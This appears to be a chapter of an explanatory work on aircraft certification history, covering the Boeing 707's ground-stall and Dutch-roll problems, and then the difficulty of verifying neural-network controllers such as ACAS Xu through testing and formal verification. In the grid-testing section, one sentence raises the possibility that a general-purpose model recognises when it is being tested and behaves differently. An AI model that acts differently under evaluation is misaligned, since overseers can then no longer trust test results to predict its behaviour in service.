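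A hypothetical jet that stalls at 120 knots has a minimum V2 of 1.2 × 120, or 144 knots. If that stall were the only concern, VR, the speed at which the pilot begins to raise the nose, could be 95 percent of V2, or 136.8 knots. But if test pilots find that the aircraft cannot lift off below 130 knots without entering a ground stall or a high-drag state, VR must be at least 1.1 × 130, or 143 knots. The distance needed to reach a given speed grows roughly with the square of that speed, and (143 ÷ 136.8)² is about 1.09. The run up to rotation therefore grows by about 9 percent, for example from 4,000 feet to about 4,370.

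In this example, the ground-stall limit affects VR only if the lowest hazard-free speed is above about 124 knots. A manufacturer whose aircraft could lift off safely at 115 knots would gain nothing from that lower speed, because the stall formula would still keep VR at 136.8 knots.

SR-422B, which came out of the Civil Aeronautics Board's 1958 review, removed the direct link to the stall. Certifying aircraft under the earlier editions had shown that the link was not essential and "might unduly penalize airplanes with superior flying qualities". Under the new rule, the margin applied at lift-off instead of at the start of rotation. With a VMU of 130 knots, the example aircraft would have to leave the ground at 143 knots or more, but the pilot could begin to raise the nose a few knots sooner. The stalling speed still had an indirect effect, because V2 depended on it and the aircraft had to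 reach V2 by 35 feet.

The new edition, SR-422B, also required manufacturers to test the effects of pilots' mistakes. They had to show that, with one engine failed, beginning to raise the nose 5 knots too early did not lengthen the take-off, and that reasonably expected departures from the normal procedure did not make it unsafe or markedly longer. The rule gave "over-rotation", raising the nose too far, as an example of such a departure. At Rome the defence against over-rotation had been a caution in a handbook, whereas manufacturers now had to demonstrate that the aircraft could tolerate a reasonable amount of it.

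### Dragging the tail at Edwards

BOAC had ordered the 707-420, a long-range version with Rolls-Royce engines, and needed approval from Britain's Air Registration Board. The Board did not consider compliance with the American performance rules enough. It had about 17 special conditions for American jets, and five more that applied to every American aircraft. One of those five, on performance, delayed the approval.

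British rules required a manufacturer to show in tests from the ground that the aircraft could lift off from a nose-high attitude. SR-422B let a manufacturer calculate VMU from measurements in flight, provided that take-off tests then verified the figures. The difference matters because a ground stall involves the runway, the wheels and the effect of the ground on the airflow, all of which are absent at altitude.

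In November 1959 Boeing took BOAC's first 707 to Edwards Air Force Base in California, which had very long runways. Engineers protected the rear fuselage with steel boiler plate and a bumper with wooden runners so that pilots could make take-off runs with the nose as high as it would go and the tail sliding along the ground. Boeing hoped to show that the 707's geometry made a ground stall impossible, because the tail would touch before the wing reached its stalling angle.

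A great deal of money depended on the result. Where a ground stall was possible, the Air Registration Board demanded double the margin between VMU and the start of rotation. If, for illustration, the normal margin were 10 percent and VMU were 130 knots, doubling the margin would raise the rotation speed from 143 knots to 156 and lengthen the ground run before rotation by about 19 percent. An airline without that much spare runway would have to carry fewer passengers or less fuel. Boeing therefore had a good reason to prove that the 707 could not stall on the ground, and it knew in advance what margin would apply if it failed to.

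Accounts of the outcome differ. A British press report from February 1960 said that Boeing seemed to have shown that the 707-420 could not enter a ground stall, so only the flight manual needed revising. According to a much later history, the tests showed that the 707 would lift off only after the pilot had lowered the nose, which sounds very like a ground stall, and Boeing responded by adding a ventral fin, a vertical surface under the tail, 39 inches deep. Both accounts could be true if the fin, or the bumper that stood in for it at Edwards, kept the nose below the dangerous angle. The press report mentions a suggestion that the fin could serve as a tail bumper, but this explanation is still a guess, and the disagreement can't be resolved without the test records.

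If the later history is right, the early Krueger flap did not remove the hazard from every version of the 707. The design of later aircraft supports this. Boeing left the ventral fin off the 707-300C and the later 707-300Bs, which had a full set of leading-edge flaps, an improved stall warning and other changes to the wing. The better leading edge seems to have reduced the need for the fin.

Britain approved the 707-420 on 28 April 1960, after a separate dispute over its handling.

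### Why certification could deal with this hazard

Ground stalls were dangerous, but regulators could address them with the methods they already had. Once investigators looked beyond pilot error, engineers could explain the stalls with ordinary aerodynamics and measure where they began. For a given weight, flap setting and temperature, VMU is a single number that means the same thing for a DC-8 as for a 707, so a regulator could add a percentage to it and apply the same rule to every manufacturer.

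The problem was unusually tractable because the tail hits the runway if the pilot raises the nose too far. A test crew could put the aircraft at the highest nose attitude possible on the runway and see what happened, and no airline pilot could later raise the nose further. The crew still had to repeat the test at enough weights and flap settings, but they could test the worst nose attitude directly instead of estimating its effects.

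The remedies were also physical. A flap delays the stall and a fin limits the nose-up angle, even if the pilot doesn't know the correct procedure. Where neither was enough, the regulator could require a higher take-off speed, and the airline would then need a longer runway or a lighter payload.

A learned controller such as the collision-avoidance network described earlier has no equivalent of the tail touching the runway. Engineers can limit the range of each input, but the network might handle the most extreme values correctly and give bad advice for an ordinary combination of mid-range values.

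The rules changed slowly, even though this hazard was well suited to testing. The first Comet received its certificate of airworthiness in January 1952, nine months before the Rome accident, and its approval relied on a caution in the handbook to address the danger. SR-422 appeared more than four years after eleven people died at Karachi, and it still set no minimum speed for raising the nose. The American rule that named the ground stall followed in July 1958, but Boeing did not have to meet it to obtain the 707's type certificate.

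## Faults found in service and changes to the 707 fleet

Besides its doubts about take-off speeds, Britain's Air Registration Board objected to the 707-420's handling in flight at low speed. The US regulator had found that the 707 met its certification basis, yet the aircraft tended to swing and rock from side to side, and pilots struggled to keep it straight with the rudder when engines failed on one wing. In 1959, its first full year of airline service, pilots lost control of a 707 four times. Nine people died, all on training or delivery flights.

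### Dutch roll

In a Dutch roll the nose swings left and right while the wings rock up and down. *Skating on thin air*, Grimstead's article about learning to fly the 707 at BOAC, traces the name to the gait of Dutch speed skaters.

The cause is the swept wing. When a gust pushes the nose to the right, the aircraft keeps moving in its old direction, so the left wing meets the air more squarely than the right wing does. The left wing therefore gains both lift and drag. The extra lift rolls the aircraft to the right, while the extra drag helps the tail fin pull the nose back to the left. The nose overshoots, and the same thing happens in the other direction.

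In the simplest theory, a swept wing's lift varies with the square of the cosine of its sweep angle. The 707's wings are swept at 35 degrees. If the nose swings 5 degrees to the right, the left wing behaves as if swept at 30 degrees and the right wing as if swept at 40:

- left wing: cos² 30° ÷ cos² 35° = 1.12, a gain of 12 percent
- right wing: cos² 40° ÷ cos² 35° = 0.87, a loss of 13 percent

The Comet's wings had only 20 degrees of sweep, so the same swing would have changed their lift by 6 or 7 percent. Boeing had chosen more sweep than its rivals to cruise faster, but the extra sweep also strengthened the link between yaw and roll.

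According to Grimstead, the 707's Dutch roll was slowly divergent, so each swing was a little larger than the one before. It was worse at higher altitudes, heavier weights and lower speeds. Instructors taught pilots to stop it with one or two sharp movements of the ailerons, the wing surfaces that control roll, just as the wings passed through level. A pilot who mistimed the movement could make the next swing bigger.

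Boeing's main remedy was the yaw damper, which it had developed for the B-47 bomber. The damper senses the nose swinging and moves the rudder against the swing. Early 707s had a "parallel" damper, which moved the pilot's pedals along with the rudder. If an engine failed and the pilot pushed a pedal to keep straight, the damper would push back. Crews therefore switched it on only after retracting the flaps on the climb, and switched it off before landing or if an engine failed. That left them without it at low speed, where the Dutch roll was worse. Later 707s had a "series" damper, whose small corrections did not move the pedals.

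Boeing knew about the Dutch roll tendency long before any airline flew the aircraft. A contributor to the pilots' forum thread *Interviews with D P Davies on certificating aircraft* quotes a pilot's account of the Dash 80 prototype's second flight. The pilot noted a significant tendency to Dutch roll in rough air at 2,000 feet, with wheels and flaps down, and recommended in the test report that directional stability get more attention. The thread does not name the pilot, who was presumably Tex Johnston.

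In his autobiography, Johnston describes riding as a passenger on an early airline 707 that would not stop rolling. Most of the passengers were ill, and the crew could not work out what was wrong. Johnston went forward, disconnected a faulty autopilot and steadied the aircraft with two small control movements. Most airline pilots had come from straight-winged propeller aircraft and had never met the problem, so Johnston, who had, was a poor judge of how hard they would find it.

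### Two engines out on one side

With one engine out and no water injection, an early 707 needed at least 111 knots for the rudder to keep it straight. If both engines on one wing fail, the turning effect is 1.6 times as great, assuming the inner engine hangs 60 percent as far from the centreline as the outer one. The rudder's force grows with the square of airspeed, so the minimum speed rises by a factor of √1.6, or about 1.26, to about 140 knots. That estimate assumes full thrust from the two remaining engines, as when a pilot abandons a landing and climbs away. A crew slowing down to land would not be flying much faster than this minimum.

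The early rudder was also weakest when pilots most needed it. It relied heavily on tabs, small surfaces on its trailing edge that use the airflow to move it. The tabs became less effective once the aircraft began to slide sideways. Hydraulic boost helped over only part of the rudder's travel, and on the larger models it began to act beyond 15 degrees. In the forum thread *Rudder Boost*, a pilot recalls that losing the boost roughly halved the available rudder movement.

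If the rudder could not keep the nose straight, the aircraft yawed, and its swept wing turned the yaw into a roll. Near the ground, the crew then had only a few seconds to recover.

### The losses of control in 1959

The first loss of control, on 3 February, began when the autopilot disengaged on a Pan American 707 crossing the Atlantic at 35,000 feet with 129 people aboard. The captain had gone back to the cabin, and the co-pilot was working on a fuel graph. The aircraft slid gently into a descending spiral, which the co-pilot noticed only when it began to shake. The captain struggled back to his seat against the acceleration and regained control at about 6,000 feet. The rudder had little to do with the incident. A few people had minor injuries, and the dive buckled parts of the wings and tail.

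The Civil Aeronautics Board blamed the dive on the co-pilot's inattention, according to a summary in the Australian Department of Civil Aviation's *Aviation Safety Digest* (1960). It also found that two other factors contributed: the autopilot's warning light had been turned down to its dimmest setting, and the Mach trim was off. Mach trim counters the tendency of the nose to drop as an aircraft nears the speed of sound. Grimstead recalls needing more than 60 pounds of pull to counter it himself, and describes the 707's trimmer as simple, with no backup. In tests after the dive, the warning light sometimes malfunctioned when the autopilot disengaged. The summary reports no design change, but these details concern the cockpit's design as much as the co-pilot's attention.

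Three weeks later, on 25 February, another Pan American crew was over Chartres, France, practising flight near the minimum control speed with two engines out. The aircraft abruptly spun to the right. The crew recovered, but the outer right engine had torn away with its mounting. All five people aboard landed safely in London. The Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 707-121 N709PA* attributes the event to the pilot's failure to maintain flying speed.

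On 15 August an American Airlines crew was training at an airfield on Long Island and had already flown landings with simulated engine failures. At about 1,000 feet, turning towards the runway, the 707 banked about 45 degrees to the left, came level, and then rolled to the right until it was upside down. It hit the ground with its wings level again and its engines producing considerable, nearly equal thrust, so the crew had probably restored power before impact. All five crew members died in the first fatal crash of a 707. The Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 707-123 N7514A* quotes the Civil Aeronautics Board's finding that the crew "failed to recognize and correct the development of excessive yaw" at a height too low for full recovery.

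Elwood Quesada, head of the Federal Aviation Agency, defended the aircraft. *Boeing Jets* (1959), a report in the New Zealand newspaper Press nine days after the crash, says he explained that Boeing and the Agency had spent five years testing and evaluating it. The Agency had been operating for less than eight months, so most of that period fell under its predecessor. He added that the military tanker version had flown thousands of hours without showing any need for a grounding. The tanker's record was fair evidence that the structure and engines were sound, but weaker evidence about airline crews practising two-engine landings. A week later Aviation Week reported that, after ten months of scheduled service, the 707 had a better performance record than most four-engine piston airliners then flying.

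The Braniff accident followed on 19 October. Boeing was about to deliver a 707-227 to Braniff International Airways, and its test pilot, acting as instructor, was showing the airline's captains how the aircraft behaved. The FTSC's *Dutch Rolls*, a talk for flight-test crews, describes the flight as part training, part customer demonstration and part flight test. The instructor started Dutch rolls with the yaw damper off, and a Braniff captain new to the type stopped them. Boeing limited the exercise to 25 degrees of bank. A pilot observing the flight reminded the instructor of the restrictions. The instructor acknowledged them, then began another Dutch roll at 40 to 60 degrees.

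This time the trainee banked right while the aircraft was already rolling right, and it went past 90 degrees. The instructor's correction sent it into a violent roll the other way, which tore off three of the four engines. Fire then burned through controls in the left wing. The loss of the three engines had also disabled the rudder boost. The crew had to shut down the remaining engine to keep the wings level, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, and the aircraft hit trees short of the intended field. The four crew members in the nose died. The four observers, including a government inspector, had moved to the rear of the cabin and survived.

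According to the Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 707-227 N7071*, the Civil Aeronautics Board found that the probable cause of the accident was structural failure during "an improper recovery attempt from a Dutch Roll" beyond Boeing's limits.

Investigators blamed the crew in all four cases. Their findings may well be right about what happened, but they leave open whether an ordinary airline pilot could have been expected to do better. American regulators had already raised that question about take-off procedures in SR-422, and Britain now raised it about handling.

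### Britain withholds approval

D. P. Davies, the Air Registration Board's chief test pilot, flew the 707-420 in the winter of 1959–60, and afterwards the Board still refused to approve the aircraft. A British press report of 5 February 1960 called the refusal a shock, though not a complete surprise. It stressed that the objection was separate from the ground-stall tests at Edwards, and linked it to the year's three training accidents. Each accident involved violent rolls, and the report inferred from them that the 707 needed above-average skill at low speed with uneven thrust.

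Boeing agreed to change the aircraft. The report listed four modifications:

- a tail fin 35 inches taller;
- a small ventral fin;
- full rudder boost on the 707-120;
- a second yaw damper.

When the aircraft slides sideways, a bigger fin pushes the tail back into line more strongly. This reduces the swing that starts a Dutch roll and gives a pilot with failed engines more time. Full boost let the pilot use the rudder's whole travel at low speed. With the second damper, the crew would no longer have to stop the swings by hand if one damper failed.

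The American regulator, the Federal Aviation Agency, had dealt with the same hazard by changing the training. After the Long Island crash, it stopped requiring 707 crews to practise landing with both engines on one side throttled back, and let them simulate the exercise at a safe height instead. Some accounts place the change after a second American Airlines training crash, in January 1961, but the British press was already discussing an altitude-only rule in February 1960, so the earlier date is probably right.

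There was a good argument for the American approach. Jet engines were reliable enough that two failures on the same wing would be rare, while practising for them near the ground had just killed five people. The rule also cost almost nothing and took effect without modifications to any aircraft. But a crew that did lose two engines would have the same weak rudder and would never have practised the landing. According to the press report, the British took the opposite approach, in which if pilots can recover from a failure, the manufacturer must demonstrate the recovery and airlines must train for it. The report described the altitude rule as sensible only as an interim measure. That seems the better reading, because Boeing was already improving the rudder on its American models.

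Practice at altitude was also dangerous. The Royal Australian Air Force lost a 707 in 1991 during training in how to fly with uneven thrust. The forum thread *Interesting Article with Photos about 1959 707 Crash in Washington State* quotes the inquiry, which found that instructors had no adequate manual, the documented limits for such flying had gaps, and the simulator was too inaccurate to replace practice in the air.

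Pilots still disagree about the British changes. In the Davies thread, a pilot with about 8,000 hours on various 707s calls the Board's modifications "overall detrimental", without saying which ones he means. Another replies that better directional stability was essential. A third remembers that BOAC's 707-436 kept up a mild Dutch roll even with the extra fin area, while the later 707-321C, with its series damper and no ventral fin, did not. These are recollections from decades later, but the third is specific and fits Grimstead's memory that the early aircraft "gently weaved its way around the world". The larger fin made the Dutch roll easier to tolerate, but the better damper seems to have done more to stop it.

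### How the changes reached the fleet

A design change at the factory, such as a bigger fin, does not alter aircraft already in service. The manufacturer can issue a service bulletin telling owners how to make the modification, but an airline can normally postpone or ignore it. An airworthiness directive makes the work compulsory. The evidence suggests that the 707's handling faults were addressed mostly through bulletins and Boeing's own programme.

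| Change | How it reached aircraft |
|---|---|
| Two-engine-out exercise moved to altitude | Federal Aviation Agency training rule, after August 1959 |
| New rudder with boost over more of its travel | Boeing service bulletin, 5 February 1960 |
| Taller fin and ventral fin | modification of the 707-420 for British approval; similar Boeing programme for other 707s |
| Second yaw damper | Boeing modification, early 1960 |
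| Rudder actuator support fitting | airworthiness directive, with a deadline of 1 January 1972 |

Boeing issued the rudder bulletin 174 days after the Long Island crash and nearly a year after the engine came off over France. The bulletin came before the official findings. The Civil Aeronautics Board's *Aircraft accident report* (1960) on the Braniff flight is dated 13 June 1960, and its *Aircraft accident report* (1961) on Long Island is dated 20 April 1961, more than fourteen months after the bulletin. The 174 days do not include the time airlines then needed to install the fix, and a bulletin did not bind them to a date.

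It is also unclear who paid for the work. Every 707 delivered by then had met the American certification standard. The British press reasoned that airlines would have to request and pay for the work themselves unless the Agency changed that standard, though it thought Boeing might choose to accept the cost as a matter of policy. Qantas did not face this question over rudder boost, because Boeing had fitted it to the airline's 707s before delivery.

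The change to the rudder fitting was compulsory. On 31 March 1971, a Western Air Lines crew lost control of a Boeing 720B, a shorter relative of the 707, during a training approach to Ontario, California, with one engine throttled back. Five people died. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1972) dealt with the failure of the fitting that supported the rudder's hydraulic actuator. After the crash, the FAA tightened inspections of the fitting and brought forward the deadline for replacing it. Operators of 707s and 720s had to replace or modify it before any flight after 1 January 1972.

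In a letter that year, the NTSB said it expected the new deadline to make similar failures much less likely. It also asked the FAA to state the operational hazard whenever a directive concerned a part critical to flight safety. Mechanics can inspect a bracket for cracks without knowing what happens if it breaks, but pilots about to practise engine failures need to know that a broken bracket could leave them without rudder control.

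### What approval had left to be learned

Boeing found the 707's low-speed faults and changed the tail when it had built only a small part of the eventual fleet. According to the Aviation Safety Network's entries, the Long Island aircraft was the 36th off the production line and the Braniff aircraft the 45th. Boeing eventually built 1,010 airliners of the family, including the 720. It had the chance to make changes early because the factory built aircraft slowly. A company sending new software to a whole fleet overnight would not have that chance. Engineers could also connect the accidents to a few physical quantities, such as fin area and rudder travel, and predict what changing them would do.

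The case against is that there had been earlier warnings. A test pilot had reported the Dutch roll on the prototype's second flight, years before the type certificate. The loss of an engine over France had shown that the two-engine exercise was dangerous, without killing anyone, but six months later the American rules still required crews to practise it close to the ground. Boeing and the regulator had at least partly recognised these hazards during certification, but judged them acceptable because test pilots could manage them. They changed that judgement only after nine people had died.

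The remedies also made the rudder's power system more important. On 1 March 1962 an American Airlines 707 rolled over after take-off from New York and dived into Jamaica Bay, killing all 95 people aboard. The Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 707-123B N7506A* records that the Civil Aeronautics Board attributed the crash to "a rudder control system malfunction". The crash shows that a rudder strong enough to save an aircraft with two failed engines can also roll it over if the system moves it at the wrong moment, though it does not show that the 1960 modification was at fault.

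Boeing was still reviewing the whole aircraft that summer. *Review of 707 safety* (Cook, 1962), a three-page draft memo to technical staff dated 15 June, sorted the possible dangers into natural phenomena, fast-acting malfunctions of a unit, pilot error and system error. William Cook, whose memoir is the usual source for the story of the Krueger flap, wrote it twelve days after an Air France 707 crashed on take-off at Paris, killing 130, and a week before another hit a hill in Guadeloupe, killing 113. To Boeing's credit, its engineers treated pilot error as a hazard to plan for and did not leave it to accident boards. But the company was drawing up these broad categories nearly four years after the 707 received its type certificate.

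Four 707 crashes killed 435 people in 1962, not counting a bombing. The toll does not show that the modifications had failed, because two of the aircraft flew into high ground, which no change to the tail would have prevented, and the fleet was flying far more than in 1959. Other dangers took longer to understand. In February 1963 a Northwest Airlines 720B crashed in the Everglades after hitting severe turbulence, killing 43, and the Civil Aeronautics Board published its *Aircraft Accident Report* (1965) more than two years later. In 1977, when the 707 had been in service for nearly two decades, a crash at Lusaka exposed a weakness in the tail's structure.

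Grimstead estimates that 707s crashed fatally eight and a half times as often as 747s over the type's whole career, but he does not give the basis for the figure. The 747 came a decade later, when simulators, navigation aids and airports were better, so only part of the difference can be due to the aircraft. Some of the difference was probably due to what Boeing had learned from the 707.

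## Why a learned controller's failures cannot all be listed

William Cook's memo of June 1962 sorted the 707's dangers into four broad groups. Today a manufacturer has to list a new aircraft's dangers one by one, estimate how likely each is, and show the regulator the result before the aircraft enters service. This works well for a machine whose parts fail in known ways. A learned controller's failures are hard to list, and the difficulty grows quickly with the number of inputs.

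### How engineers list an aircraft's failures

Engineers start with what the aircraft has to do. For example, it has to slow down on the runway, so they ask how braking could go wrong. The brakes might not work, might grip on only one side, or might come on during take-off. Each of these is a failure condition, and its severity sets a limit on how often it may occur.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
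|---|---|---|
| Minor | slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | much more work for the crew, perhaps injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

Regulators call the last level "extremely improbable". The training company Sassofia (2024) explains in a summary of the European guidance that engineers should not expect such a condition to occur in the entire life of all aircraft of the type. If 1,000 airliners of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they fly 90 million hours in total. A condition with a probability of exactly one in a billion per flight hour would then have about a 9 percent chance of ever occurring.

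The International Federation of Airworthiness derives the figure by division. The goal is less than one accident caused by aircraft systems in 10 million flight hours. If a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each may use up a hundredth of that allowance:

10⁻⁷ per hour ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour

The rule assumes that the list has 100 conditions. If an aircraft had 10,000, each could meet the target and the fleet would still have an accident every 100,000 hours. The target therefore protects passengers only if the list is nearly complete and not much longer than the rule assumes.

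To estimate how likely an unwanted event is, engineers often draw a fault tree, starting with the event at the top and working down to its causes. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1* (1982) describes this as the "how could it happen" approach. In an invented example, a jet has two yaw dampers, each of which fails once in 10,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both dampers will fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours. But if the tree shows that both use one electrical supply, which fails once in a million hours, the jet will lose all yaw damping about a hundred times as often.

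Under the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), engineers must consider further failures during the same flight as well as a first failure, including hidden ones, unless the combination is extremely improbable. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments; Final Rule* (2024) updated the requirements for airliners. The current guidance, the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, still covers calculating average probability per flight hour.

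### What applied in 1958

Boeing obtained the 707's certificate without any of this arithmetic. Part 4b required manufacturers to design equipment so that a malfunction would not endanger the aircraft, but it set no probabilities. American regulators added the "extremely improbable" standard in 1970, and the FAA's first guidance on the analysis appeared nearly 24 years after the 707 entered service. Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised the fault tree only in the early 1960s, for the Minuteman missile, and Boeing adopted it afterwards.

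In 1958 officials asked about particular failures they already knew to be dangerous, such as the loss of an engine on take-off. They approved the 707 without a formal list of possible failures, so it is poor evidence that such lists make aircraft safe, though it would be unfair to fault Boeing for not having one.

### Why checking the code is not enough

Software needs different treatment because it does not wear out. A mistake in a program causes a failure every time the conditions that trigger it occur, so the failure rate per hour depends more on how often those conditions occur than on the program itself. Regulators therefore look at how developers wrote and tested the software. The main standard is DO-178C, which the industry body RTCA published in 2011. It requires developers to produce more evidence when a fault would have worse consequences, and software that could cause a catastrophe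 falls under Level A, the strictest level.

Developers write down requirements, trace each one to the code that carries it out, and trace the code back again. If nobody can connect a line to a requirement, they have to remove it or justify it. They write tests from the requirements and measure which parts of the code the tests exercised. At Level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the rule "warn if the aircraft is low and sinking fast", this takes three tests:

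- low and sinking fast, which gives a warning;
- high and sinking fast, which does not;
- low and sinking slowly, which does not.

The requirements may still be wrong or incomplete. But a conventional program is unlikely to do something nobody asked for, because a person has to account for the code behind each behaviour.

A neural network could pass the same checks while giving terrible advice. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is a real counterpart to the network described earlier. Each of its prototype networks has about 13,000 weights and 300 nodes, or small calculating units. The program multiplies numbers by weights, adds them up, replaces any negative result with zero, and repeats this layer by layer. The main check in the code is whether a number is negative. A single encounter runs that check on 300 numbers, so one test covers both outcomes if some are negative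 and some are not.

Developers also cannot trace each requirement to the part of the network that carries it out. Suppose a requirement is to turn right when another aircraft approaches from the left. No particular weight does this, because nearly all of them contribute to every answer. Developers could measure test coverage by which combinations of nodes switch on rather than which lines of code run, but 300 nodes have up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many of these can never occur, but the rest are still too many to test.

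DO-178C remains useful for showing that the computer runs the approved network correctly. Whether the network deserved approval is a separate question.

### What a test shows about nearby inputs

No one can test every input to a learned controller, so each test has to be evidence about nearby inputs. How far that evidence extends depends on how sharply the controller's output can change as the input changes.

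Scale every input to run from 0 to 1. Suppose that when the inputs change, the output changes by at most L times the largest change in any one of them. Mathematicians call L a Lipschitz constant. Now divide each input's range into steps of width d and test the centre of every cell in the resulting grid. No value is more than d/2 from a tested one, which gives two formulas:

error between tests ≤ L × d ÷ 2

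number of tests = (1 ÷ d)ⁿ, where n is the number of inputs

If L is 10 and engineers can accept an error of 0.05, d must be 0.01, or 100 values for each input.

| Controller | Inputs | Tests needed | Time at a million tests a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple controller | 3 | 10⁶ | 1 second |
| ACAS Xu network | 5 | 10¹⁰ | under 3 hours |
| Small colour image, 32 by 32 pixels | 3,072 | 10⁶¹⁴⁴ | impossible |

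Engineers can test a grid over five inputs on a computer, though not in flight. A coarser grid does not help with the image, because even two values per input would require about 10⁹²⁵ tests. This count exaggerates the difficulty, since most of these images would be random speckle that no camera could record. But nobody has a formula that separates realistic images from the rest, so engineers can't limit the grid to realistic ones.

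The formula also needs a small adjustment for a controller that chooses between options. An ACAS Xu network gives each possible advisory a score, and the scores change gradually even though the advice switches abruptly. Within a cell, each score can differ from its value at the tested centre by at most L × d/2. If the best advisory leads the next by more than L × d at the centre, the advice is therefore the same throughout the cell. Where two advisories nearly tie, the test cannot rule out a change of advice elsewhere in the cell. A finer grid narrows the region where this happens but does not eliminate it.

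In practice, L is hard to estimate accurately. Engineers can calculate an upper limit on L for a trained network by multiplying the most that each layer can amplify a change, but the result is usually far too high. If it is twice the true value, they need twice as many steps for each input, or 32 times as many tests for five inputs. The argument also assumes that the controller behaves the same way in tests as in service, which may not hold for a general-purpose model that can recognise a test.

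The same formula applies to aircraft, but L is usually small because of the physics. Below the stall, a wing's lift rises almost linearly with angle of attack, so measurements at 4 and 8 degrees give a good estimate for 6. The lowest safe lift-off speed, VMU, changes smoothly with weight and temperature, so Boeing could fly a few combinations and calculate many of the others.

Interpolating between test points fails near the stall. An engineer who measured lift only at angles of attack of 10 and 18 degrees could miss the peak between them. Airflow can change just as sharply near the speed of sound. Engineers know roughly where to expect these changes and concentrate their tests there. A neural network's output can also change sharply, but no theory comparable to aerodynamics predicts where.

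### Proofs about a collision-avoidance network

Formal verification can cover the inputs between the grid's test points, because a program called a verifier mathematically analyzes every input in a region at once. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied its method to the prototype networks for ACAS Xu, and researchers have used ACAS Xu as a standard problem for verification since then.

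ACAS Xu began as a set of tables. Engineers had calculated the best advisory for a huge number of encounters, but the tables took up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. An array of 45 networks could approximate them in less than 3 megabytes. There is one network for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values for the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation. Each network takes as inputs the distance between the aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five possible advisories ("clear of conflict", and weak or strong turns to the left or right), and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

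Developers had tested an earlier version of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues argued that this could not rule out faults between the tested points. The grid formula supports their argument, because if each encounter counted as one point, spreading the points evenly over all seven quantities would allow fewer than eight values for each.

To prove a property, Reluplex searches for an input that violates it. A network consists of linear equations, which computers solve efficiently, except that each node replaces negative numbers with zero. Each node therefore either passes its number on or outputs zero, and trying every combination could take 2³⁰⁰ steps. Reluplex instead lets nodes break this rule temporarily and repairs them one at a time. It considers a node's two cases separately only after five repairs have failed to settle it. Often, once it had split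 about 10 percent of the nodes this way, the limits it had worked out settled the rest. If it rules out every violating input, the property holds throughout the region.

| Property | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the "clear of conflict" score stays below a set limit | 45 | proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the proofs |
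| In similar encounters, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each | all proved | 11 hours |
| If the intruder is near and coming from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5 hours |
| With large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | no answer | |
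| With large vertical separation after "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | violated | 11 hours |

The program also proved three more properties, each for one network. The 35 violations were acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. The violation in the last row was a real fault, in which the network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

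The group also measured how far from a single tested input the result still holds. Around one input, the advice changed somewhere within a distance of 0.05, but nowhere within 0.025. Around another, it stayed the same out to 0.1, but proving that took four hours, compared with six seconds for a distance of 0.01.

Verifiers have improved a great deal since then. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu cases within the limit of 116 seconds per case. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reported that three tools did so again, with 139 proofs and 47 violations. The whole set now takes at most six hours. In 2017 a smaller set took about ten days, not counting the cases that ran out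 of time. Some of the gain comes from hardware, because the newer tools use graphics processors.

Networks that classify images are harder to verify. In one set of 200 cases with 3,072 inputs each, the best tool of 2026 settled 160. The tool's developers proposed the set and left out the easiest cases, so the result understates what the tools can do. But the property being checked is modest. It requires only that slight changes to the pixels of one known picture do not change how the network classifies it. Such a proof covers faint noise but not fog, glare or an object missing from the training pictures. Researchers can train networks to make these proofs easier, but this usually makes the networks somewhat less accurate. One network trained this way classified about 84 percent of its test pictures correctly, and a verifier could prove the answer stable for 66 percent.

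Finding a violation is easier than proving that none exists, because a search can stop at the first bad input, while a proof has to rule out all of them. In 2025, two tools found violations in all six cases for a network with 1.2 million inputs.

A regulator would also have to trust the verifier. Ladner and colleagues recorded wrong or unsupported verdicts from eight of the 13 tools in 2026. The winner had one, while a tool with a late programming error had 955. The runner-up had none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. The year before, Kaulen and colleagues found that some inputs violated a property on one computer but not on another, because the machines rounded numbers differently. A proof used for certification would therefore have to cover the onboard computer's arithmetic. The organisers want tools to eventually produce proofs that other programs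 can check.

### Properties that nobody wrote down

A verifier can check only the properties that engineers give it. Even for ACAS Xu, whose networks have five inputs each and have been studied for years, the list of properties is in doubt.

Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, checked the ten properties from 2017 against the tables that the networks were meant to imitate. Four of the ten failed on at least one of the five tables. For instance, after an advisory to turn right, the tables do not always give "strong right" when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. Katz and colleagues had checked that property on only one network, so they may never have meant it to apply more widely. Two of the four failed properties concern scores, which the new study did not keep, so the comparison is rough for those two.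 Even so, nine years later it is unclear which of the ten properties the system should satisfy.

The same study compared five of the networks with the tables, state by state. The networks matched the tables 92 to 99 percent of the time when the table's advisory was "clear of conflict", but only 57 to 70 percent of the time when it was a turn. Some mismatches may be harmless, such as a strong turn instead of a weak one, but Boniol and colleagues do not separate them by severity. None of the ten properties measures this agreement.

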